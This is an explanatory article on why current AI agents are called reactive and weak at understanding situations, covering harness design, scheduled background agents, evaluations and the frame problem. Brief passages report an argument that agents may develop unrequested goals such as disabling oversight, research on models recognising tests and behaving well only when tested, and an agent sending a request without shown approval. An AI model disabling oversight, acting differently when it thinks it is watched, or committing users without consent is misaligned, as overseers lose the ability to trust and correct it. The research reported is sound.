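# Situational understanding and proactive behaviour as limits of current AI systems

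## The claim and the terms it depends on

Many researchers find situational understanding and proactive behaviour weak or missing in current AI systems. A system with situational understanding picks out the relevant facts of a setting, understands what they mean for the goal and predicts what will happen next. The engineer Mica Endsley described these three levels for human operators. A system behaves proactively when it anticipates a need or problem and acts to address it without being explicitly asked. A secretary who notices that a client's flight lands after the meeting starts, and offers to move the meeting, shows both abilities. The common complaint about AI systems is that they show neither, and only deal with the request they are given before waiting for another.

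The complaint concerns the user's situation, whereas AI safety researchers use the similar phrase "situational awareness" for a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, such as whether someone is testing it. Most of the evidence for and against the complaint comes from large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and Claude, and from the agents that developers build on them. Part of the complaint follows directly from how these models run.

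### How a language model runs

A program sends the model some text, the model generates a reply, and the computation ends. During that call, the model can only take into account what fits in its context window, which holds the instructions, the conversation so far and any documents or images the user has supplied. Nothing runs between calls, so no process tracks the time or keeps working on the last question.

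A chat looks continuous because software outside the model supplies the continuity. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, offers developers an interface that is stateless by default, so the developer's program resends the whole conversation with every request. Anthropic's *Context windows* describes how each message and reply accumulates in the context window. Developers can also write the earlier replies by hand, and the model will continue from them. A newer option, still in beta, keeps the conversation on Anthropic's servers so that the program sends only new messages. A thread expires five minutes after its last request, and the option does not make the model work during that time.

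The same design limits what a user can teach a model during a conversation. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025) compares language models with the expert systems of the 1980s, which kept explicit facts and rules in a knowledge base. When an operator gave an expert system a new fact, the system kept it. If a user tells a language model that Google has a new chief executive, the model can use the fact for the rest of that session, but the next user gets no benefit from it. Changing the model itself takes further training, which is slow and expensive.

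An agent is a model plus a harness, which is the software around the model that supplies tools, memory, permissions and the loop in which the model runs. The harness first puts descriptions of the available tools, such as a web search, a file editor and an email account, into the context window. When a tool would help, the model generates a structured request that names the tool and fills in its arguments. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context as text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model produces a final answer or the harness reaches a limit. A harness can also save notes to a file and put them back into the window days later, and much of what developers call an agent's memory works this way. According to *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026), the harness of an agent that helps unasked must also keep track of unfinished work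 and control whether a result is held back, sent to the user for review or put into effect at once.

An agent that seems to work all afternoon is a long series of separate calls to the model, and the harness determines when the next one happens. In most products, a user's message triggers the first call, but the model doesn't require this. In scheduled and always-on assistants, a clock or an incoming email can trigger it instead.

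### Three premises

The complaint contains three premises, and it is quite possible to hold one of them and reject the others.

The first premise is that present systems start nothing unasked. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Agent*, say that most agents "remain dormant" until a user gives an instruction. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (2025) says that bare models give output only in response to specific input, but grants that agents built on them have a degree of autonomy. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) offers evidence against the premise. In its experiment, agents ran in a loop with a persistent memory and no task beyond the instruction "do what you want", and they found things to do. Szeider (2026), in *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, counted three patterns across 18 runs. Several models, including Claude Opus, turned at once to philosophical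 questions about their own nature, whereas GPT-5 turned to systematic production. The experiment is only a partly convincing counterexample, since an experimenter started the loop and kept it going, and "do what you want" is still an instruction. It does show that a model without a task can still find something to do once something calls it. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* also disputes the premise, arguing that agent-like behaviour can emerge in a system without anyone having designed it, including subgoals nobody requested, such as disabling oversight.

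The second premise is that current systems understand real situations poorly. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2025) make this claim in *Knowing Isn't Understanding*. They argue that generative agents treat understanding as resolving explicit queries, which limits the agents to what users can put into words, though users are often unaware of what is missing or risky. Outright denials of the premise are hard to find. The review *From Language to Action* (2025) comes closest. It takes the view that language models align closely with the core properties of agents and can now interact with their surroundings through tools and several kinds of input. Bădică and colleagues report mixed findings on the related ability to infer what other people believe and want. In one line of work, agents understood the reasons behind a conversation partner's behaviour; in another, models had serious trouble inferring others'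 intentions and needs when coordination was complex.

According to the third premise, agent loops, planning and memory do not fix these shortfalls. Kaur and colleagues hold that such additions let a system do more without improving its understanding of the problem. They add that more autonomy can make matters worse, because early and decisive action changes the surroundings and may erase evidence that the agent misread the task. The position paper *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents* likewise argues that agents remain fundamentally stateless and unpredictable whatever memory and tools developers add. *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents* took the opposite view in 2023, arguing that models could already plan and adjust their plans when the environment changed, and so were well suited to serve as the core of an agent. Oh and colleagues accept the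 first premise, describing current research and deployment as largely reactive, but deny that the remedy has to wait for a better model. They argue that the same model can prepare help in advance, using computing power the user leaves idle.

The two camps are partly talking about different things. Oh and colleagues show how software can make an agent start work, while Kaur and colleagues doubt that the agent will know which work is worth starting. Oh and colleagues' tests give that doubt some support, because even the strongest of 23 combinations of model and harness fell well short. A loop with a timer could therefore settle the first premise without settling the second.

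### Reactive, proactive and autonomous

The vocabulary comes from 1990s research on software agents, and its meaning has changed since. *Intelligent agents* (Wooldridge and Jennings, 1995) proposed a "weak notion of agency", in which one system has four properties. Autonomy means that the agent operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state. Social ability means that it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people. Reactivity means that it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes in it. Pro-activeness means that it also takes the initiative in pursuit of a goal.

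In this scheme, reactivity is a merit. A good agent is both reactive and pro-active, as a good driver both brakes for a child and plans the route. Current authors mostly use "reactive" as a criticism of systems that begin work only when someone gives them a request. The word had a third use in robotics, where it described designs that followed the work of the roboticist Rodney Brooks. In *A Roadmap of Agent Research and Development*, Jennings, Sycara and Wooldridge (1998) describe these "purely reactive" designs, in which simple behaviours map perception straight to action without any model of the world, and criticise their short-term view. A language model that reads a hundred pages before it answers is hardly reactive in the robotic sense, but it is reactive in the current sense.

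The meaning of "proactive" has also shifted. The 1995 definition requires goal-directed initiative but doesn't specify who sets the goal. Wooldridge and Jennings open their article with a more demanding example, in which a digital assistant sees an email saying that a conference has accepted its user's paper and, "without prompting", starts looking into travel. Recent work includes such unprompted action in the definition. Oh and colleagues define proactivity as anticipatory behaviour that addresses a user's needs, opportunities or problems without an explicit request. Organisational research, which Kaur and colleagues draw on, goes further and describes proactivity as self-initiated, future-oriented action that deliberately departs from a prescribed role.

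Much apparent disagreement comes from this shift in definition. *From Language to Action* counts models' ability to reason and plan "when asked" as proactivity. That is fair under the 1995 definition but close to a contradiction under the anticipatory one. Bădică and colleagues, who use the four classic properties, credit language-model agents with a degree of proactiveness because the agents have planning modules, but hesitate to call them autonomous because they rely on prompts.

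Lu and colleagues define the anticipatory sense in a way that can be scored. Suppose an email from John proposes a meeting. A reactive agent waits for the user to say "schedule a meeting with John", while a proactive one reads the email and offers to schedule it. They write the agent's prediction as Pₜ = f(Eₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ), where Eₜ stands for events such as the arriving email, Aₜ for the user's activities and Sₜ for the state of the surroundings, such as the open files. Pₜ is either a task to offer or nothing. The agent succeeds at time t if it offers a task and the user accepts, or if it offers nothing and the user needed nothing. An agent that offers help at every event will therefore score badly.

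The meaning of "autonomy" has changed least. Jennings and colleagues admitted that the term was hard to define and settled for acting without direct intervention, though they noted that others also required learning from experience. For language-model agents, the most useful part of the definition is carrying out a task without step-by-step direction, regardless of who set the task.

### Four cases

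A few familiar systems show how far these properties come apart.

| Case | What starts the work | Autonomous | Reactive (1995 sense) | Pro-active (1995 sense) | Proactive (anticipatory sense) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A change in temperature | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nightly backup | The clock | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent working ten hours on an assigned task | A user's request | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
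| The same agent reporting an unrelated fault | A user's request for something else | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Jennings and colleagues themselves use the thermostat as an example. They count it as autonomous but not as an agent, because it is incapable of flexible action. Wooldridge and Jennings quote a remark by the computer scientist Yoav Shoham that answers the objection that a thermostat pursues the goal of 20 degrees. Shoham says that describing a light switch as a cooperative agent, which passes current whenever it believes people want it to, is perfectly coherent but adds nothing to the simpler mechanical description.

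The backup is a more awkward case for the first premise, "AI systems start nothing unasked", because the program runs at two in the morning without anyone asking for it then. Read literally, the premise would make AI systems less capable than a scheduled server job, and a developer could refute it in a minute by adding such a job. The premise must therefore mean that the system does not identify the need itself. An administrator foresaw that a disk could fail, and the program only runs the backup at the set time.

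During its ten hours, the agent may split the job into parts, abandon one approach and try another without help. That is plenty of initiative in the 1995 sense, but the system is still reactive by current usage because the user named the need at the outset. It would still be reactive if the job took a hundred hours. Records for the length of task that agents can complete are therefore evidence of autonomy, but very little evidence of whether an agent would notice something nobody had mentioned.

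Suppose that the agent, while moving a database, finds a payroll script that has been failing for a week, and reports it. Oh and colleagues would class this as "out-of-task" assistance. They would also distinguish reporting the problem, which leaves the decision with the user, from repairing it without asking. The yes in the last column is still open to dispute, because Lu and colleagues want an agent that opens the interaction itself, and here the user opened it by assigning the database job. A standing instruction to mention anything odd would further weaken the case for a yes, since the user would then have asked for the report. Anyone who tests proactive behaviour therefore has to disclose the agent's instructions. The example also depends on the second premise, because an agent can only report the script if it recognises that a failed payroll run matters to somebody.

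### Judges and oracles

Tests of these abilities rarely have an answer key. Whether an unrequested offer was welcome is a matter of opinion, and collecting opinions from people is slow, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another system's answers. Lu and colleagues built theirs from human verdicts. Three annotators marked each proposed task as one they would accept or reject, the majority decided, and the researchers trained a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,640 such entries. On 120 further entries the judge reached an F1 score of 91.80% against the human verdicts. (F1 is a single figure that falls both when a grader accepts what people rejected and when it rejects what people accepted.)

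That is a good result on a small sample, and it may not carry over to subtler questions. Oh and colleagues asked LLM judges to rate how far a user would trust an agent, and the ratings mostly followed how well the agent had done the work. They changed little when the agent had gone further, or less far, than the user wanted. But among the 30 people in a companion study, a single misstep of that kind sharply reduced trust even when the outcome was correct. The judges' scores are therefore more reliable evidence of the quality of the work than of whether the user wanted it.

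An oracle condition is a test run in which the system is given the missing information. For example, an agent that books restaurants might fail 60 times in 100 when the guest's allergy appears only in an old email. In the oracle run, the testers write the allergy into the request. If failures drop to 10, most of them came from not finding the fact. If they stay near 60, the agent could not use the fact even when it had it. The comparison doesn't show whether the agent missed the email because it was unable to find it or because nothing in its instructions led it to look.

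## Acting without being asked: triggers, schedules and background agents

A language model on its own starts nothing unasked, but a program can call it without waiting for a person, and a growing number of products work this way. OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that people talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram, runs its model every 30 minutes by default. According to OpenClaw's documentation, setting the interval to zero turns these runs off. The model, tools and memory stay the same, but unless the user has set up other automatic jobs, the agent then does nothing until somebody writes to it.

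Reactivity in this sense is mostly a property of the product. Once called, the model has to find something worth doing in what the harness has put into its context window. A timer guarantees that the model is called, but it doesn't help if the model answers an empty request with "How can I help?" and stops.

### One cycle of a background agent

Suppose an airline emails a user at 10:05 to say that tomorrow's noon flight will now leave at nine. The user is in a meeting and doesn't see the email. An agent that runs like OpenClaw would handle it as follows.

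When the timer fires at 10:30, the harness decides whether to call the model. It skips the run if the time falls outside the hours the user has allowed, if the agent is busy with other work, or if the user's checklist file exists but is empty. The checklist can give each task its own interval, such as every 30 minutes for the inbox and every two hours for the calendar, and the harness then includes only the tasks that are due.

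Next, the harness loads the context, which by default includes the conversation so far, the checklist, and any notices from other jobs for the agent. It adds a standard prompt with instructions to follow the checklist strictly, not to infer old tasks from earlier chats, and to reply with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention.

The model doesn't have the airline's email yet. Because the checklist mentions the inbox, the model requests the email tool. The harness runs the tool and calls the model again with the new messages. The model can now act, for instance by drafting a note that moves the user's morning appointment, or it can ask the user a question or reply with the code word and do nothing. Under a sample checklist in the documentation, an agent that gets stuck should write down what is missing and ask next time.

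If the reply consists of the code word and no more than 300 other characters, the harness discards it. Otherwise it sends the alert to the user's chosen chat channel. No channel is set by default, so a new installation can check the inbox all day without sending any alerts. The harness also saves the exchange in the session's transcript and records when each task last ran. At 11:00 the model has no information about the 10:30 check except what the harness gives it, so without a record it could announce the same flight change every half hour.

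The standard prompt leaves little room for initiative. An agent that follows it strictly will report the flight if the checklist mentions urgent email, but it has no instruction to look for a clash with the dentist appointment. The documentation also describes broader instructions, to consider outstanding tasks and to check in on the user during the day, but the default prompt includes neither. A user can give the agent more freedom by deleting the checklist file, because the run then goes ahead and the model decides what to do. If the file exists but is empty, the run is cancelled.

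### What starts a cycle

A user, an outside event or a schedule can trigger the cycle, and each has its own delay and cost.

| Trigger | In the flight example | Delay before the model sees the change | Cost while nothing happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | The user asks whether the flight is on time | Until the user asks | None |
| Outside event | The mail service alerts the harness to the airline's email | Almost none | None |
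| Schedule | The harness starts a check every 30 minutes | 15 minutes on average, 30 at most | One check every 30 minutes |

With event triggers, someone has to connect each source and decide which events justify a call. An inbox that receives 200 emails a day would cause 200 calls if every email triggered one. Some problems also produce no event, such as a client not answering for a week, and only a scheduled check will detect them. Many systems therefore combine triggers with scheduled checks. In OpenClaw, a finished background job can wake the agent quickly, and a developer who sends it a notice by hand can choose between an immediate run and the next scheduled one.

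An agent that checks for events every 30 minutes makes 48 checks a day. If each check takes one call of 20,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), the agent processes 960,000 tokens a day, most of them to establish that nothing has happened. An event that arrives at a random moment waits 15 minutes on average. In general, checking every m minutes at c tokens per check uses 1,440c/m tokens a day, and the average wait is m/2 minutes, so halving the wait doubles the token use. Checking every five minutes would cut the average wait to two and a half minutes and raise the daily total to 5.76 million tokens. Real checks can use more, since a model that opens the inbox needs at least two calls.

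OpenClaw's own estimates fall well above and well below 20,000 tokens. A run that includes the full conversation history takes about 100,000 tokens, or 4.8 million a day at the default interval. A run in a fresh session takes 2,000 to 5,000, or 96,000 to 240,000 a day, but it leaves out the conversation. If the user mentioned last week that only the noon flight left time for a school play in the morning, the fresh session won't include that remark, and the new time will look like a minor change.

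Cost has also affected who can use these agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the reporter Sabrina Ortiz that the company first limited its background agents to its expensive Pro plan partly because they need a lot of computing power. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that OpenAI credited more efficient models when it extended the agents to the cheaper Plus plan in December.

### What the assistants of 2026 do unasked

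Three large companies launched background agents for the public within about six weeks. Meta's Muse appeared in early September 2026, judging by the date of an earlier story linked from Slashdot's *Anthropic Takes On Muse With Claude Duet* (2026). OpenAI followed on 29 September with agents called dots. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) compares dots to Muse because both aim to act across a user's apps and services. Anthropic announced Claude Duet on 21 October.

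Each dot runs on GPT-6 Astra and works on a separate computer in the cloud, where it can browse the web. Users can link it to any of over 4,000 apps. Keverenge describes an OpenAI demonstration in which a dot detects that its user is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals for delivery, with prices. The user picks one, and the dot prepares the order but waits for approval before placing it.

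OpenAI promises that dots will "find ways to help before you ask", and its *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists several examples. Only some of them involve anticipating a need. A dot that notices a price cut on a television its user bought weeks ago, and checks whether the shop will refund the difference, has found a need that nobody mentioned. A dot that looks for flats within the user's budget is probably carrying out a request. The list also includes catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*, describes the same example as a "standing assignment", in which the user has told the dot to watch the bill. In that version the dot resembles the nightly backup, though it can also look for a better deal.

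Dots have different permissions for reading and acting. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that dots can review connected apps and run scheduled checks between conversations, but that the research they start themselves uses read-only tools. A dot can therefore find the airline's email unasked but can't rebook the flight as part of that research. Users can write Custom Rules that require approval for actions that change something, or that forbid them, and OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. In the television example, the dot starts the refund request only after the user approves. Subscribers in the United States approve purchases through the Wallet payment feature, and users always change passwords themselves.

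Claude Duet has a similar division. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Duet* (2026) announced it as a research preview, with a waitlist, for subscribers on two paid plans in the United States. Duet sends a brief each morning, drafts next steps and then stays quiet until something needs the user. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Duet*, gives the example of a café owner who is about to open a branch in Chicago. Duet has built a checklist of 41 items from the owner's last two openings and reports that 33 are done or on track, that it is watching seven and that one needs the owner today. It has filled in the form for a health permit but waits for approval to pay the $640 fee. It has drafted refunds for wrong delivery orders and asks before sending an email to an investor.

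In the example, once the owner has paid the fee, Duet mentions that it has asked the county for an inspection on one of two dates, and nothing in the exchange shows the owner approving that message. The request is sensible and few owners would mind it, but it commits the business to something. *Anthropic introduces Claude Duet, a proactive AI agent for professionals* (Dotson, 2026) reports that an automatic classifier checks Duet's messages for leaks of sensitive information, and that Duet checks with the user before important actions. That approval rule leaves the agent or its safeguards to decide which actions are important.

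These examples come from the companies selling the products, which chose scenes where the agent guessed right. The examples show what the agents can start without being asked, but not how often they make unwanted interruptions or whether their interventions are well judged.

Accounts from early users are few and anecdotal. The most enthusiastic comes from Ortiz, who had been "one of the biggest skeptics" of agents and had rarely found them helpful. Ortiz opened the Dots tab in the ChatGPT app out of curiosity, finished the setup and, without typing anything else, began getting notifications about things the dot had spotted. Ortiz found them amazing but doesn't describe any, so readers can't judge whether they were hard to spot. The account is still directly relevant to the premise, because Ortiz gave the dot no assignment.

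Anthropic warned that the Duet preview might misread an email thread or misjudge what is urgent. Duet also gives personal errands less priority than work. The favourable examples Dotson reports come from Anthropic's own staff and mostly involve ordinary delegation. Boris Cherny, who works on the company's coding agent, talks through a to-do list with Duet on walks, and the head of the Duet team uses it to schedule interviews with users. A person could do much of this with an assistant that acts only when asked.

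### Agents with no task

All these products give the model something to look at, such as an inbox or a calendar. In the no-task experiment mentioned earlier, Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, gave the models neither a task nor input of this kind. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* reports 18 runs of ten cycles each, three for each of six models from 2025: Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, o3, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

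At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note to itself, and the harness immediately called the model again with that note and the earlier history. The agent could store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who replied briefly and didn't start conversations. It couldn't act on the outside world. The prompt left the agent free to do what it wanted, but also included the instruction that it "must proactively choose what to explore".

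In seven runs, including all those of GPT-5 and o3 and one of Grok's, the agent set itself a project and worked through it. One o3 agent started by recalling what it knew about ant colonies. It then invented a route-finding algorithm in which simulated ants leave repellent as well as attractive trails, and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it traced the code by hand and found four bugs. In four other runs, the agents experimented on themselves. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start its next cycle by messaging the operator, but it started by rereading its notes. The remaining seven runs, including all three of Opus's, followed the philosophical pattern.

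The agents pursued their chosen subjects over several cycles. The choice was fairly predictable from the model, which Szeider attributes to training rather than self-awareness. Three matching runs out of three are weaker evidence of that predictability than they seem, because Szeider ran the models at low temperature, a setting that reduces randomness in word choice, so similar runs were to be expected. But Grok showed all three patterns in its three runs, even at a temperature of zero.

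The result is weak evidence about whether agents would act on someone else's needs. The agents had no user to help and no surroundings in which anything could go wrong, so an ant algorithm was about as useful as any other project. The prompt also encouraged exploration. A prompt that described the agent as a caretaker with nothing scheduled might have produced quite different goals. Szeider also observed that no agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session. That is mildly reassuring, but the agents had little opportunity to do so in ten cycles with a notebook and a message tool.

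### Whether a timer counts as a request

A sceptic can object that a scheduled model is still only reacting, with a timer in place of the user. OpenClaw fits this description, because its harness sends the model a wake-up prompt 48 times a day as a user message, the same form a user's request takes.

The usual reply is that people act on cues too. A nurse may make hourly rounds on a schedule, but if the nurse finds a patient's drip loose and fixes it, nobody would call that a reaction to the clock, because the clock contained no information about the drip. Likewise, what starts an agent's computation need not determine its content. A better question is how much of the need the trigger and standing instructions already specify. "Tell me if my internet bill goes up" specifies all of it. "Anything urgent in my inbox?" specifies where to look but leaves the agent to work out what matters. A dot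 that mentions the cheaper television without any instruction about prices has to identify the need itself.

The reply works against the claim that a timer rules out initiative, but the comparison with the nurse is imperfect. Between rounds, the nurse can hear a fall in the corridor or start to worry about a patient and look in sooner. A model isn't running between calls, so it can't begin to worry then unless the harness uses idle periods for computing. It can change what it will check next time. An OpenClaw agent, for example, can add tomorrow's flight to its own checklist, but the documentation advises users who want this to happen unprompted to put an explicit line in the wake-up prompt. Hospitals also tell nurses to use their initiative, so what the agent does after such an instruction can still count as initiative, though the user has to think of asking for it.

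Waking an agent more often won't ensure that it finds needs nobody has told it to look for, because it can read the airline's email within seconds and still not recognise why three hours matter.

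## What it means to understand a situation

To see why the new departure time matters, an agent has to connect the airline's email with the rest of the user's morning. Pilots and control-room operators face the same kind of task, and the standard account of it comes from research on them. In 1995 Endsley defined "situation awareness" as perceiving the elements of one's surroundings "within a volume of time and space", understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen to them in the near future. *Expansion of situations theory for exploring shared awareness in human-intelligent autonomous systems* (2024) quotes the definition and notes that Endsley meant a "state of knowledge", separate from the assessment process that produces it. A system can therefore search many documents carefully and still misunderstand the situation.

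### Three ways to book the wrong room

Suppose an office manager asks an AI assistant to book a room for a client meeting on Thursday from one to three. The boardroom on the sixth floor is free. In a month-old message in the inbox, the client mentions that a colleague who is coming uses a wheelchair. In another message, the building manager announces that the lift will be closed for maintenance on Thursday from two until evening.

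An assistant that fails at perception checks the calendar, sees a free room and never opens the building manager's notice. One that fails at comprehension reads both messages and may even add "lift closed from 2 pm" to the invitation, but treats the closure as a nuisance for people who dislike stairs. Failure at projection is subtler. The assistant connects the lift with the wheelchair and checks that the lift will be running when the guests arrive at 1 pm, but it books the boardroom without anticipating that the guest who uses the wheelchair won't be able to get down at 3 pm.

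The booking is the same in all three cases, so a test that scores only the booking can't distinguish between them, even though they need different fixes. In an oracle run, where both messages are pasted into the request, the first assistant might well choose a room on the ground floor. The other two already had the messages, so the oracle run would give them no new information.

The levels also depend on one another. The assistant has little reason to look for building notices unless it understands that a visitor's mobility affects the choice of room, so a failure of comprehension can cause a failure of perception.

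Critics of Endsley's account have long complained that it invites circular reasoning, in which an investigator says a pilot crashed because of lost awareness and then cites the crash as proof. Saying that a model failed because it doesn't understand the situation can be circular in the same way. A tester can avoid this by asking the system what it found, concluded and predicted, and scoring those answers separately from its action. According to *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025), a test called SA-Bench evaluates language models at all three of Endsley's levels.

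### Knowledge and recall

Nearly any current model can state that a wheelchair user can't reach the sixth floor of a building without a working lift. The assistant that failed at comprehension had this general knowledge too, but didn't apply it to Thursday.

Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, tried to measure the gap between knowing a fact and using it. They wrote 1,145 everyday requests that could not work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the flaw with numbers to encourage calculation. The best of the 12 models, Claude Opus 4.7, identified the flaw and declined to go along with it in only 54.8% of cases. The researchers selected requests that a strong model had failed, so the results don't measure how often models fail in everyday use.

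Wu and colleagues then took cases in which four of the models had recognised the flaw but helped anyway, and asked those models about the underlying fact on its own. The models answered correctly in more than 90% of these cases, and the researchers conclude that the models have the knowledge but the framing of the task suppresses it. The retest doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it covered only cases where the model had already shown that it knew something was wrong. In another 29% to 60% of replies, depending on the model, the model carried out the task without raising any problem, and the retest doesn't show what it knew in those cases.

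Recalling details from a long text is also different from understanding a situation. Developers often test a large context window by hiding one sentence in hundreds of pages and asking for it. If the manager asked when the lift closes on Thursday, the assistant would know what to look for and would only have to find it. But the request for a room mentions neither the lift nor the wheelchair, and nothing in the several hundred emails connects the two. The assistant has to make that connection itself, even if its context window is large enough to hold both messages.

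### What a model knows about itself

AI safety researchers use "situational awareness" to mean a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. It matters to them because a model that recognises a test could behave well only during the test. In 2024, Rudolf Laine and colleagues built the first broad measure of it, the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has more than 13,000 questions in seven categories. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) lists some of the abilities these questions test, including whether a model can report facts about itself, recognise its own writing, identify the setting in which it is running, and follow instructions that depend on such knowledge. All 16 models in the original study scored better than chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, was still far below a human baseline on some tasks.

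Those models have since been replaced, and later ones are good at recognising tests. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five closed questions about whether the exchange was a test. The researchers selected the questions to suit each model and scored each transcript by the share of "test" answers. Their main measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 highest, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors.

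The researchers treat these figures as an upper bound on what a model would notice unprompted, because the questions raised the possibility of a test. Part of the skill may also be sensitivity to writing style. In a side experiment, models from all three companies rated real conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most natural, and which model wrote a conversation explained about 11% of the variation in scores.

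A model's skill at recognising tests doesn't carry over to understanding a user's circumstances. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 models, most of them from 2025, with 36 engineers, doctoral students and high-school students. The median model beat the people on only one of the 13 abilities compared, which was judging whether a text came from a test, training or real use. It did not beat them at reading social cues or inferring what somebody else believes. The human score for judging where a text came from was probably easy to beat, because few people have practice at it. The best models were also much stronger than the median and beat all three groups of people on nine abilities. Still, the median model's result fits what each task requires. Tests of AI systems resemble one another, so a model can learn their style from many examples, whereas the guest's wheelchair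 is mentioned in only one email.

### The frame problem

How does anyone pick out two emails from several hundred without first working through all the others? The computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes raised an early version of this question in 1969, when they described the frame problem.

In its narrow form, the frame problem is a problem in logic. A program that reasons in formal logic can use only the facts that its sentences state or imply. If a sentence says that painting a door changes its colour, the program can't infer that the door is still in the wall afterwards, so the programmer has to add that too. With 100 possible actions and 1,000 facts about the world, the program could need up to 100,000 such sentences, nearly all stating that an action leaves a fact unchanged. Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay as they are unless something changes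 them. *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems* (2025) credits Murray Shanahan with work of this kind.

The wider form has lasted longer. *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (2025) describes it as the inability of an AI system to separate important factors from unimportant ones by itself. The philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated it in 1984 with a robot that must fetch its spare battery from a room where the battery and a time bomb sit on the same wagon. The first robot pulls out the wagon and is blown up, because it had not worked out that the bomb would come along. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions one after another. The bomb goes off while it is still making deductions, just after it has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls. A third robot, built to sort relevant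 consequences from irrelevant ones, stays outside the room, working through thousands of irrelevant consequences in order to ignore each one. Checking whether a fact matters also takes time, so a competent agent has to leave most facts unexamined.

Two related problems are often also called the frame problem. *ProRAC* (2025), a study of how language models reason about actions, distinguishes all three. The ramification problem concerns an action's indirect effects, such as the bomb moving with the wagon. The qualification problem concerns an action's preconditions, which are very hard to list in full. The study links language models' errors to all three problems.

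The narrow frame problem doesn't arise for language models, because they have no list of logical sentences to update. Unlike Dennett's third robot, which examines facts one at a time, they process everything in the context window together, and training has shaped how much each part influences the answer. They thus pick out what is relevant by learned habit, which works quickly and well except when a request looks like one kind of situation but is really another.

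### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a Mastodon user told four chat assistants that he wanted to wash his car and that the car wash was 50 metres away, and asked whether to walk or drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral all recommended walking, and that people discussing the post online soon brought up the frame problem. The example fits the qualification problem better, because it depends on a precondition nobody thinks to state, that the car must be at the car wash to be washed there.

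Opper, a company that gives developers access to many models, ran a larger test that month. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that five of the 53 models said "drive" in all ten attempts and 33 never did. Of 10,000 people asked the same question, 71.5% said "drive", so it is less trivial than it looks. Some of the models' correct answers were also suspicious. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving in its first run on the grounds that walking burns calories and producing food pollutes. Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, an older, lightweight model, was right in all ten attempts, while the much stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro was right in four.

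A model can say "drive" to the car wash because it has worked out that the car must be there, or because it tends to choose driving anyway. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, separate the two by asking each question twice. The second version includes a small edit that removes the hidden constraint, such as saying that the user only wants to buy a gift card at the car wash. A model's selectivity is S = p₁ − p₂, where p₁ is how often it picks the action the constraint requires when the constraint applies, and p₂ is how often it picks the same action when the constraint is gone. A model that always says "drive" has p₁ = p₂ = 1, so its selectivity is zero.

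They wrote 100 such pairs, checked them with human raters and tested ten models on them, using the versions available in July 2026. The table shows results for four of the models and for the raters. Small mismatches are due to rounding.

| | Picks the constrained action when it is needed (p₁) | Picks it when it is not needed (p₂) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
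| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

The best model did as well as the raters, and the other nine did worse. The raters had an advantage, because the researchers kept only the pairs on which the raters agreed. All ten models applied a constraint that wasn't there more often than they missed a real one. Most of the constraints they missed were of the car-wash type, where some object has to be present. On those questions the models picked the right action 73% of the time, compared with 92% or more for every other type. When the user wanted new tyres put on a car and the shop was across the street, the models on average recommended driving in only 46% of attempts.

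A second experiment suggests how the mistake comes about. It used seven models with public weights, which made it possible to read off the probability of each answer, and varied the distance to the car wash from ten metres to 100 kilometres. A system that understood that the car had to be at the car wash would prefer driving at every distance. At 100 metres, six of the seven models preferred walking however the question was phrased, and they switched to driving between 200 metres and three kilometres. Their preferences changed with distance in much the same way as for a trip to a coffee shop, only shifted towards driving. The models had treated the need for the car as one more consideration to weigh against the short walk, when it should have settled the matter. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave the right answer, but its preferences changed with distance in the same way, and its preference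 for walking was weak to begin with.

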